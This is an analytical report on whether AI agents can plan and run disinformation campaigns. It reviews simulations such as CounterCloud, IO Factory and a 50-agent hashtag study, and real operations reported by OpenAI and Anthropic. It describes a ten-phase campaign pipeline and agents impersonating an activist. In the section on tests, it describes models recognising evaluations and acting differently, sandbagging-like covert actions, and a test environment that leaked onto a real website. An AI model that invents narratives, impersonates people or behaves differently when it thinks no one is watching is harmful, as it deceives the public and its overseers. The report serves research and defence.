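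But the provider sees only what passes through its own model. OpenAI also found accounts on X posting false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. Its models did not appear to have written any of the posts, so it had to link the accounts to the cartoon group by their public behaviour, much as an outsider would. It could not establish which institution the people in that group worked for.

If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the provider cannot see the prompts or uploads and has no account to ban. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. The best-documented campaigns are therefore likely to be those of careless operators who used another party's servers, and a careful operator's logs may never be found.

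The operator has the fullest record and often the strongest reason to misrepresent it. Its logs are convincing only if someone else can check that they are complete, for instance if an independent party received copies as the campaign ran. Outside researchers usually have only public posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied Moltbook without independently confirming that every account was non-human, and limited its conclusions accordingly.

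### Measuring spread and effect

Follower and view counts are easy to find but can be misleading measures of spread. OpenAI (2025) examined an operation it calls Stop News, whose YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no evidence that anybody had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have received more than four retweets.

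Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a measure that follows a story's movement instead. Ben Nimmo was then head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media. An investigator first finds the insertion point, where the operation planted its story, and then looks for breakouts, moments when the story spreads organically into a new community. The scale has six categories:

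| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The story stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and had died out a couple of hours later |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | A pro-Chinese spam network posted on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
| 3 | It breaks out repeatedly on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
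| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | Reuters briefly reported a fake Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters called Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| 6 | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Leaked Democratic Party emails led to resignations |

The scale works for any source, so an investigator can use it without knowing whether a person or a machine started the story. But it doesn't always match the spread test, which requires at least one real person outside the campaign to repeat the story, whatever its category. A campaign can reach Category 2 by opening accounts on a second platform, even if no outsider repeats its story. A Category 1 story may have passed between real people within one community.

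Nimmo distinguishes spread from impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and its invitation to one encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, along with about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo asks whether the turnout was a success for the organisers or the lack of violence a disappointment, which outsiders can't answer without knowing what the Russians wanted.

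The scale has another gap, which agents may make more important. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral and misses those that work by building relationships or joining a community. An agent could spend months befriending thirty people on Eastmere's allotment forum and change how they vote, and the campaign would still be rated Category 1.

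To measure an effect on opinion, researchers need to know what would have happened anyway. In a simulation they can run the same town twice, once with the campaign's agents and once without them, which is how *IO Factory* does it. The effect is then

effect = (change with the agents) − (change without them).

If trust in Eastmere's mayor falls from 6.0 to 5.2 with the agents, and from 6.0 to 5.7 without them, the campaign accounts for 0.5 points of the 0.8-point fall. One pair of runs could differ by chance, so researchers need to repeat the comparison. A version in which the extra accounts post about gardening would also help, because it would test whether more posts on any topic are enough to shift opinion. Nobody can rerun a real election without the bots, so this kind of evidence comes only from experiments.

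### Experiments with a person in charge

A useful experiment on a human-machine team would measure how much the person contributes. Researchers could ask a model for false stories about an invented town, then show volunteers unselected stories, stories selected by a person, and stories edited by a person. Goldstein and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with claims that propagandists had already made up. With an invented town, researchers could also tell who came up with the claim, and no volunteer would leave with a false belief about a real place. Researchers should tell volunteers in advance that some of the material is false, and log how long each selection and edit takes.

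To test a delegated campaign, researchers need a closed copy of a social network, with simulated residents and no connection to the internet. They give the agents an aim, such as lowering trust in a fictional mayor, but no story to spread. After that, they may intervene only to stop a run for safety. They should fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, so that nobody can select only the impressive ones.

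To test whether the agents adjust to feedback, the researchers could show them scrambled reactions in half the runs, so that a story the residents mocked might appear popular. The agents are responding to feedback if they abandon stories that appear to be failing, whether or not they are, but are only producing variety if they switch stories equally often whatever reactions they see.

Researchers need to check that a "closed" test environment is actually closed. Meta disclosed that a mistake in another company's test environment had let an early version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model interact with a real website during a cybersecurity test. The same mistake in a disinformation experiment could expose real people to a false story.

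### Counting lies that nobody asked for

To test whether agents would start a disinformation campaign without direction, researchers must not ask them for one. They would instead give the agents ordinary jobs in the closed environment, such as selling water filters, finding volunteers for a litter-pick or running a newsletter. Each agent would have the means to publish and files of facts, some of them inconvenient for its job. Its instructions would not mention deception or tell it to succeed at all costs because, as Summerfield and colleagues argue, a model that lies after being given such instructions may only be following them.

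The researchers have to define what counts as an invented narrative before they start. A reasonable definition would require several messages that support the same false story, contradict the agent's own files and help it do its job. Two people who do not know the details of the run should read the output independently. The researchers should count single lies separately, because these are likely to be more common and could give an early warning.

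Some false stories will be ordinary errors. Investigators can estimate how many by giving other agents the same files and a task that false stories would not help them complete, such as filing the water utility's results by date. If these agents also claim that the water is contaminated, and do so about as often, the claims are probably errors. If agents make the claim only when frightening customers would help them succeed, error is a much less likely explanation.

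Suppose the researchers complete 200 runs and find no invented narratives. If each run has a probability *p* of producing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* runs. For 200 clean runs the bound is 1.5%, which would allow up to 15,000 invented narratives in a million comparable runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 200 clean runs can't show that. If it were one in a thousand, the researchers would see no invented narratives in 200 runs 82% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

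The 1.5% bound is too low if the runs resemble one another. Ten repeats of 20 different jobs make 200 runs, but if a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the job, the researchers have in effect looked at 20 cases, and the bound rises to about 14%. Missed events also raise the bound. If readers overlook one invented narrative in five, it rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

One completely logged run in which an agent invented a narrative, even though it had the true results and nobody had asked for a lie, would show that an undirected campaign can at least begin. That run would be much more informative than a single run with no invented narrative, but it would provide little evidence of how often this happens. One such run in 200 would suggest a rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 2.4%.

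### When a model recognises a test

All these figures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and recent findings give good reason to doubt that. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2025 research in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. It also reports UK AI Security Institute figures for two Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of cases against 11.0%), so a researcher who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

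A model's output may therefore be a poor guide to what it has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on six models. In all six, the probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behavior.

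*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues that provides evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. When the researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested in the reasoning that models write before they act, the rate of covert actions changed. Other work in the same review found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, and that knowledge of tests picked up in training may make models safer even when they never mention it.

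If the model recognised some runs as tests, a clean result in the Eastmere experiment could be much weaker evidence. Suppose it recognised 45.5% of the 200 runs and always behaved well in those. Only the other 109 runs would then be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound would rise from 1.5% to about 2.8%. The evidence could be weaker still, because the runs with the most obvious temptation to lie are probably also the easiest to recognise. An artificial scenario can also make a model behave worse than it ordinarily would, because the model may take it for fiction and play the villain, as Gemini seemed to do with its stage directions.

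Researchers can make a test harder to recognize by giving the model dull, realistic jobs, with untidy files and long stretches in which nothing happens. After each run, they can ask the model whether it had identified the run as a test, and report the results separately for runs in which it had. They can also add or remove obvious signs of a test and see whether the number of lies changes. If it does, runs without lies are a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

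The best check is to examine agents doing real work. The filter company could regularly compare a random sample of its agent's posts with the test results in its files. It would need to do so without telling the agent, and to keep the logs of anything it found.

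## Can AI agents run a whole campaign in a simulation?

Some researchers have built closed social networks and let AI agents run campaigns in them, from planning to posting. A person chose the purpose in every experiment, so all of them concern delegated campaigns, but they differ in how much else the person supplied. They also raise the question of whether a simulated public reacts at all like a real one.

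### CounterCloud and the propaganda factories

CounterCloud was an early attempt, in 2023, to automate as much of a campaign as possible. An anonymous developer using the name Nea Paw built it in two months with OpenAI's models and ran it for less than $400 a month, according to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023).

The system monitored news sites and Twitter accounts that Paw had selected. It chose which articles to answer, wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists, and drafted replies to tweets. Some of the rebuttals contained made-up stories or historical events. In the main test, the system ran for three days without anyone intervening. Paw then rebuilt it around a freely available model and ran it for two more days.

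Paw realised early on that CounterCloud needed something to argue for, so Paw instructed it to support the United States and Joe Biden and to oppose Russia and Donald Trump. The articles it answered supplied the topics. CounterCloud could dispute what others had written but couldn't create fresh arguments, and Paw remarked that disagreeing with someone is much easier.

The public never saw any of this output while the system ran, because the articles and tweets appeared only on a password-protected website. Paw was tempted to release the system to see whether people would engage with it, but decided that this would cross a line. In *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about CounterCloud, Banias (2023) called the system "totally autonomous" but did not release it either. Paw's estimate that 90% of the content was convincing is therefore the developer's own opinion of the system.

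Two years later, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* made the broader claim that influence operations can now run "end-to-end" on ordinary computers. Its author, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, tested a small part of such an operation. He gave four small models eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter. Each model used each persona to reply to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each discussion, it wrote one reply to the original post and one to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies in total.

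A version of Qwen3-30B scored every reply for how well it kept to the persona's style, tone and political stance, with no human raters involved. It was also one of the four models that wrote the replies, so a quarter of the replies it scored were its own. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model, and the replies became more extreme when the model had to argue against somebody.

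These findings help show whether a cheap model can stay in character. The experiment did not test whether it can choose a narrative, run accounts or find an audience, and Olejnik did not measure persuasion. *AI propaganda factories from state actors to individual micro actors*, from King's College London, describes a fully automatic system as one that also schedules its posts and keeps conversations going, but the experiment tested only single replies.

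### Fifty agents and one hashtag

Orlando and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, placed 50 agents in a simulated network. Ten were campaigners and 40 were ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and all the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model well behind today's best.

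The researchers compared three levels of shared knowledge. At the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. At the second, they also knew who their teammates were. At the third, they met privately every five rounds to review how their posts had done. Each suggested three tactics, and a separate agent picked the five most popular and sent them back to the group. The October 2025 version of the study reports these averages from three runs at each level:

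| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of original posts with the campaign's hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The prompt supplied the candidate, the goal and the hashtag. It did not require a false claim about anyone, and a campaigner could have done its job fully by praising the candidate's policies. The deception was that "state-sponsored" operators ran the accounts while posing as ordinary users. The study therefore tests whether agents can coordinate, and it provides almost no evidence about whether they can invent a story.

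The first column shows surprisingly strong coordination. Even when campaigners didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts. Each campaigner had 49 other accounts to re-share, nine of them teammates, so choosing accounts at random would have produced about 18%. Presumably the campaigners found one another through the hashtag, which nobody else knew at the start.

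The second column drew much of the attention because knowing one's teammates appeared to have nearly as much effect as planning with them. Orlando and colleagues write that the three levels differed only in the information the agents had, and that no agent received explicit guidelines on coordination. But in their published version, the prompts that gave agents their teammates' names also included an order to coordinate with them, described as "not optional". The rise from 0.82 to 0.96 could come from the names, the order or both. A fourth condition with the names but no order would have separated their effects.

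The strategy sessions have a similar problem, because their prompt told the agents to focus on message consistency, audience engagement and collaboration. The agents repeatedly recommended much the same things: keeping to one message, engaging with receptive users and promoting one another's posts. The researchers point out how closely these recommendations resemble real influence operations.

According to the paper's October 2025 version, a random number generator, not the model, governed which actions an agent took. The model then wrote the content.

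The hashtag figures are weak evidence of influence on the public. They cover all posts, including those by the ten agents told to use the hashtag. When the agents were given only the goal, the standard deviation was 0.19, larger than the entire increase from 0.42 to 0.54. The hashtag did reach ordinary users, and more than 80% of the sympathetic ones had adopted it after seeing only ten campaign posts. But re-sharing a post that contained the hashtag counted as adoption, and Orlando and colleagues caution that adopting a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign.

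Most posts did not spread far either. A post has a depth of zero if nobody re-shares or comments on it, one if it gets only direct reactions, and so on. The average depth was between 0.53 and 0.60, so at least four in ten campaign posts must have got no re-shares or comments.

In April 2026 Orlando and colleagues published a version with ten runs at each level. The figures for re-shares within the group hardly changed, at 0.83, 0.96 and 0.95, which makes that result much more reliable. The hashtag figures are identical to the earlier ones, including the standard deviations. That would be very unlikely if they included the seven new runs, so they probably still come from the original three.

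Press coverage also mentioned a larger version with 500 agents, which the published paper describes in an appendix. It had 100 campaigners and 400 ordinary users and ran for 300 rounds, but each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in any round, or about 12 actions per agent. Coordination again increased with shared knowledge. A measure of how far campaigners re-shared the same posts rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and then 0.40. The average campaign post set off a chain of between 2.2 and 2.7 posts, including itself, compared with about four in the small network. The researchers give one figure per condition and do not report how much results varied between runs. They also give no hashtag figures, so the larger version supports their conclusions about the campaigners better than those about the public.

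The headline of the university's own article, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), ends "Without Human Direction", but in the text a bad actor still sets the goal and picks the team of agents. The article quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that this is "already technically possible". He is right about coordination among agents that a person has chosen and given a goal.

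### A thousand operators

*IO Factory*, which Olejnik and six co-authors published in August 2026, comes much closer to a whole campaign. Its simulation has three kinds of agent. Civilians represent the public, operators run the campaign's public accounts, and a manager with no public account reviews progress and sends the operators private guidance.

The campaign passes through ten phases, which the researchers based on earlier descriptions of real operations:

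1. **Reconnaissance:** the operators analyse the population.
2. **Narrative design:** the operators and the manager draft storylines.
3. **Infrastructure:** the operators establish their accounts.
4. **Content production:** the first campaign posts appear.
5. **Laundering:** operators relay the material through other accounts.
6. **Integration:** they join conversations that civilians can see.
7. **Amplification:** they circulate the material more widely.
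8. **Absorption:** they step back while civilians continue to encounter it.
9. **Adaptation:** the manager assesses progress and may send the campaign back to an earlier phase.
10. **Evaluation:** the system records the outcome.

The researchers specify only a target belief and the direction to shift it, such as toward less trust in public institutions. A model then generates narratives for the operators to spread, each with a core message and emotional hooks. This is the main advance over the USC and Naples study, where the prompt already contained the message.

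The main experiments used 10,000 civilians, 1,000 operators and the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Each experiment consisted of 13 matched pairs of runs, one with the campaign and one without. In the first experiment, the campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. In the second, it tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The shifts below are on a scale from 0 to 10, after subtracting any shift in the matching run without a campaign.

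| Target belief | Intended direction | Shift in that direction | Measured exposures that changed a civilian's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | Up | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Trust in Russia | Up | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Trust in public institutions | Down | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three shifts are statistically significant but small, with the largest about 3.4% of the scale. The average shift probably hides larger changes in individuals. In the experiment on public institutions, a measure of the spread of civilians' scores was 4.71 with the campaign and 3.87 without it.

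The researchers also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. They say this run shows that the software works at that size, but their evidence of opinion change comes only from the smaller experiments.

### How one post changes one opinion

A post in IO Factory has no effect until a civilian encounters it. A model then acts as judge. It reads the post and rates its relevance to the target belief, the side it takes, its persuasiveness and the judge's own confidence in the reading. A formula turns these ratings into a change in the civilian's score:

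Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The seven factors are:

- *p*, how persuasive the judge considers the post
- *τ*, how much this civilian trusts the account that posted it
- *u*, how readily this civilian changes their mind
- *r*, a weight that shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before
- *λ*, an update rate that the researchers set for each belief
- *d*, the direction in which the post pushes the belief
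- *γ*, the judge's confidence

The software adds Δ to the old score and keeps the result between 0 and 10.

Suppose a simulated resident of Eastmere has a score of 6.0 for trust in public institutions and sees a post accusing the council of hiding a water test. The following values are invented. The judge rates the post's persuasiveness at 0.6 and its own confidence at 0.8. The resident's trust in the account is 0.5, the personal weight is 1, and the update rate is 0.1. The post pushes trust down, so *d* is −1, and the resident hasn't seen it before, so *r* is 1:

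Δ = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024

The resident's score falls from 6.0 to 5.976. If the same post appears again and the decay factor is 0.5, *r* drops to 0.5 and the score falls by another 0.012, to 5.964. The researchers can also set a minimum for *r* so that repeating a post always has some effect.

With these values, it would take 14 different posts to lower the score by 0.336, the average shift in the real experiment. Each civilian in that experiment had about 60 measured exposures, enough for small shifts to add up.

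### What the result depends on

The formula assumes that a message which seems persuasive will change somebody's mind, which is the claim a sceptic would most like to see tested. Once the judge has rated a post as relevant and persuasive, and the civilian has some trust in the account, the formula multiplies these values and moves the score in the post's direction, with no way for the civilian to disagree. Doubling λ would also have roughly doubled the shifts, without any improvement in the campaign.

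The researchers acknowledge this. They argue that writing assumptions about persuasion into a visible rule is better than leaving them hidden inside a model. This is reasonable for comparing one simulated campaign with another, but the rule can't provide evidence that its assumptions are correct.

The formula omits two factors that matter particularly for disinformation. The first is whether a post is true, so an accurate report of a bribery conviction and an invented one would have the same effect if the judge gave them the same ratings. The second is the civilian's current opinion, except at the ends of the scale. A resident who firmly trusts the council and one who has doubted it for years would change their opinions by the same amount, unless they differed in their trust of the account or their personal weight.

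The judge is another weak point. Models designed the narratives, chose the actions, wrote the posts, advised the operators and judged the results, and a model may well rate highly the kind of argument that models write. The researchers describe the judge's ratings as measurements inside the simulator, not ground truth, and call for comparisons with human ratings. Using the same judge in both halves of a pair keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't correct any errors the judge makes about what persuades people.

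The manager's reports also include how far the civilians' beliefs have moved, which makes it much easier to adapt the campaign. A person running a campaign in Eastmere would see only likes, replies and perhaps an opinion poll, and would have to guess the rest.

Finally, the researchers wrote much of the campaign themselves. They set the order of the phases and the conditions for moving between them. On each turn, an operator chose from a list of permitted actions, and the software checked the choice before carrying it out. The researchers also defined the beliefs. Their definition for public institutions describes the low end of the scale as seeing them as "corrupt, captured, incompetent, or abusive", which already contains most of a narrative. How much this scaffold contributed to the campaign, compared with the model, is a separate question.

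In each pair, the run without a campaign has neither operators nor a manager, so the comparison shows only that adding a thousand accounts with a shared purpose changed the civilians' scores. It can't show whether the manager helped, whether the ten phases were necessary, or whether the operators would have done just as well by posting the same complaint every day.

Olejnik's blog post announcing the work, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, is much less cautious than the paper. Olejnik writes that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign", whereas the paper states that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness".

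One of these statements is about who chose the actions and the other is about what the actions would achieve, so they don't quite contradict each other. Olejnik also explains in the post that before each run the researchers specified what to influence, in which direction and within what limits, so they delegated the campaign to the agents. The word "first" is also debatable, because Paw described CounterCloud as fully autonomous in 2023. IO Factory's stronger claim is that its agents completed the loop of planning, posting, measuring the response and revising their plans. But readers who see only the blog post's title will probably think the campaign influenced real people.

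### Simulated people

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that language models in a social network influence one another and connect with similar accounts, as people do, but that the models' toxic posts followed different patterns from people's. A simulation could therefore reproduce how people form friendships while misrepresenting how they argue, which would be a serious fault in a study of political campaigns.

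A crowd of models can also agree for reasons unrelated to a campaign. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment on how large a group of agents could get and still reach consensus. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest group tested. If a simulated public adopts one view, the reason may partly be which model plays the public and how many copies of it are running.

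Results from a small network may not carry over to a large one either. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. This makes the 500-agent and 100,000-civilian runs useful, and is a good reason to repeat each several times. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) write that the processes by which beliefs form and spread among interacting models "remain poorly understood".

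IO Factory avoids part of this problem. It uses a formula to change the civilians' scores, so the result doesn't depend on a model reporting a change in its opinion, and the paired run accounts for any drift. But models still write the civilians' posts, so the models' tendencies can affect what other civilians read.

The simulated networks are also unusually favourable to a campaign. In the USC and Naples study, one account in five belonged to a campaigner. IO Factory had one operator for every ten civilians, which would mean 2,000 fake accounts in a town of 20,000 people. Even so, only about half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator's account. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that their network had no moderation or account suspensions, and that real operations make up a smaller share of the population. Simulated residents also can't check a claim outside the network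 by ringing the water company or asking a cousin who works there.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) describes a system of agents that reached more than 85,000 users in a seven-day health disinformation campaign. The paper's walkthrough doesn't make clear whether those users were real, simulated or hypothetical, so it is hard to give the figure any weight.

### How the studies do on the five tests

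The tests concern the goal, the claim, the chain of actions, the spread and the adjustment to how people react.

| Test | CounterCloud | *AI Propaganda factories* | Orlando and colleagues | *IO Factory* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The developer chose it | The researcher assigned each persona a stance | The prompt supplied it | Researchers chose the belief and the direction |
| **Claim** | The model made up stories to support the developer's positions | No false claim required | No false claim required | The model drafted the narratives; the paper reports no check of whether they were false |
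| **Chain of actions** | Three days unattended, but nothing published | Writing and scoring single replies | Unattended inside the simulation, with some choices left to chance | Unattended inside the simulation, within set phases and permitted actions |
| **Spread** | No audience | No audience | Simulated users only | Simulated users only, who relayed little |
| **Adjustment** | To new articles, not to readers | Not tested | Agents mentioned what was popular; no altered feedback | The manager revised its guidance; no altered feedback |

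All four fail the test on the goal, as any delegated campaign would.

The simulations provide their strongest evidence on whether agents can carry out the full chain of actions in a campaign. IO Factory's agents went from a target belief to a finished campaign without a person approving any step, and that result stands even if one doubts the formula. This is good evidence that a delegated campaign can run unattended in a simulated network, even with an open-weight model.

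The claim test is hard to settle for either system. CounterCloud produced invented events, but Paw had designed it to use made-up stories as one way of answering an article. IO Factory's model had more freedom, but its simulated world contains no facts about Russia or public institutions against which to check a narrative, so "Officials are corrupt" could be a lie, an opinion or an accurate statement.

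The most informative measure of spread is how often civilians passed campaign material on. IO Factory's relay measure was low, at 0.154 in the runs about insects and Russia and 0.002 in those about public institutions. The first figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.375. Opinion changed most in the public institutions experiment, where civilians relayed the least, which suggests that the operators' own posts caused most of that change.

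At the end of those runs, about 43% of the measured civilian posts were about public institutions. The researchers didn't measure the topic in the runs without a campaign, so nobody can tell how much of this discussion would have happened anyway.

Both network studies contain signs that agents adjust their behavior. One of Orlando and colleagues' agents explained that it wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. This explanation may be accurate, or the model may have produced it only because it was asked for a reason. IO Factory could test whether its own agents respond to feedback by altering the feedback they receive. This would take little extra work because its software already controls what the manager sees and records every action that follows.

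## Have AI agents run campaigns on real social media?

The simulated campaigners in the study by Orlando and colleagues had free accounts and faced no moderation. On real platforms, accounts cost money, platforms often remove them, and most people ignore their posts. Even so, people running influence operations on real platforms have given models more and more of the work since 2025. In September 2026, US officials described a further step in which AI agents did everything from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages. There is much less public evidence for that step than for the earlier ones.

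### From writing posts to deciding when to post

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported on a service that ran political campaigns for paying clients. Its operators used Claude to write for their fake accounts, which was common by then, but also to decide when an account should comment on or share other people's posts. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas*, the service kept a running record of each persona's activity and changing political views so that the persona stayed consistent across platforms and languages.

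Deciding whether to share a post is easy, but an operator with 100 accounts must either do it all day or give the accounts a fixed rule, which makes them easy to recognise. The service had therefore delegated some decisions about individual actions. The clients' interests still determined the purpose and what the personas argued, and the operators could stop at any time.

GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, may have gone further. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who received the company's leaked internal documents, wrote that GoLaxy's content "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the company mined social media profiles, built personas that could tailor their messages to an audience, and allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election. It also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the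 US Congress, which suggests an interest in American politics but doesn't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign there.

GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Axios lists DeepSeek's reasoning model among the company's tools, but DeepSeek released that model a year after Taiwan voted, so any personas active before the election must have run on something else. People clearly chose the purpose. The phrase "adapts in real-time" suggests that software chose at least some of the replies, but it is unclear from the published descriptions who invented the claims and whether anyone approved the posts.

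### What OpenAI and Anthropic saw in 2026

Reports from model providers show more clearly which decisions people made and which the model made. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes users of accounts, probably of Chinese origin, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. ChatGPT was helping to build tools that would then run as ordinary software.

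Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. None ran without people, though one in Bangladesh came fairly close.

One person there wrote a program that prompted Claude to write false news in Bengali, in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight.

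The operator decided which party to support (the Awami League, out of power since 2024), which opponents to smear and whom to fool (rural supporters with limited literacy). Claude made up the stories. This is the clearest case in these reports of a model inventing false claims in bulk for a real campaign. The campaign couldn't respond to what viewers said, because its videos were queued weeks in advance.

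Another network let its model converse more freely but gave it less freedom to publish. Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network's members shared an AI agent whose memory files held standing instructions, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, take on his identity and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation.

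Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues foresaw this use in 2023. Yet the same network had a committee that approved content and reviewers who passed material up to managers. People can evidently delegate one part of a campaign while reviewing and approving another part themselves.

In Kenya, by contrast, one person decided on the messages before using Claude to write sets of 50 tweets that looked spontaneous. CSET tested the same kind of human-machine team in 2021, with a model that wrote less well.

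The purposes are also unusually easy to see in Anthropic's cases. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, and changed political sides depending on who was paying. An operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates used a file to give Claude the same mission, dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, in hundreds of sessions.

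The most recent of these reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* of 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that used a great deal of human labour. The first, from Russia, ran a fake think tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing who employed them. The Russians used AI mainly to write internal reports, but also for some forged "leaks", according to passages from OpenAI quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of Nimmo's scale, higher than any other it has disrupted. People seem to have made all four decisions.

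They also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. Because operators sometimes exaggerate to their superiors, internal documents, including GoLaxy's, may overstate what a campaign did.

In the second campaign, from Iran, the model again mostly supplied wording. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and to draft emails offering them to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 pieces under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran.

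The four decisions in these cases divide roughly as follows:

| Operation | Purpose | False claims | Individual actions | Continue or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-hire service, 2025 | Clients | Personas followed the clients' line | Claude decided when to comment or share | People |
| GoLaxy, if the documents are accurate | People | Unclear | Software, at least in part | Presumably people |
| Bangladesh (Anthropic) | One person | Claude, on themes the person set | Software, on a fixed schedule | The same person |
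| Iranian exiles (Anthropic) | The group | People and the agent | The agent in some conversations; a committee approved content | People |
| Kenya (Anthropic) | One person | The same person | The same person | The same person |
| Russian think tank (OpenAI) | People | People, with AI help on some forgeries | People | People |
| Iranian bylines (OpenAI) | People | People | People | People |

Except perhaps for GoLaxy, every operation in the table relied on a hosted model.

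### The New York Times report

In a New York Times report of 18 September 2026, as carried by The Indian Express, officials and security researchers said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run campaigns faster and on a larger scale than people could easily manage. Once the operators launched hundreds of agents, the agents created networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The operators built the agents on Chinese open-weight models, so no provider could see how the models were being used.

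The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports the strongest claim. US officials told the New York Times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages, and that this was among the first such cases.

If that is right, these were delegated campaigns on real platforms, of the kind IO Factory had only simulated, and the agents would have done more than any model in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. But "every stage" in this description begins with the accounts, after somebody has decided whom to target and why. It is also unclear from the description whether the agents came up with the false stories.

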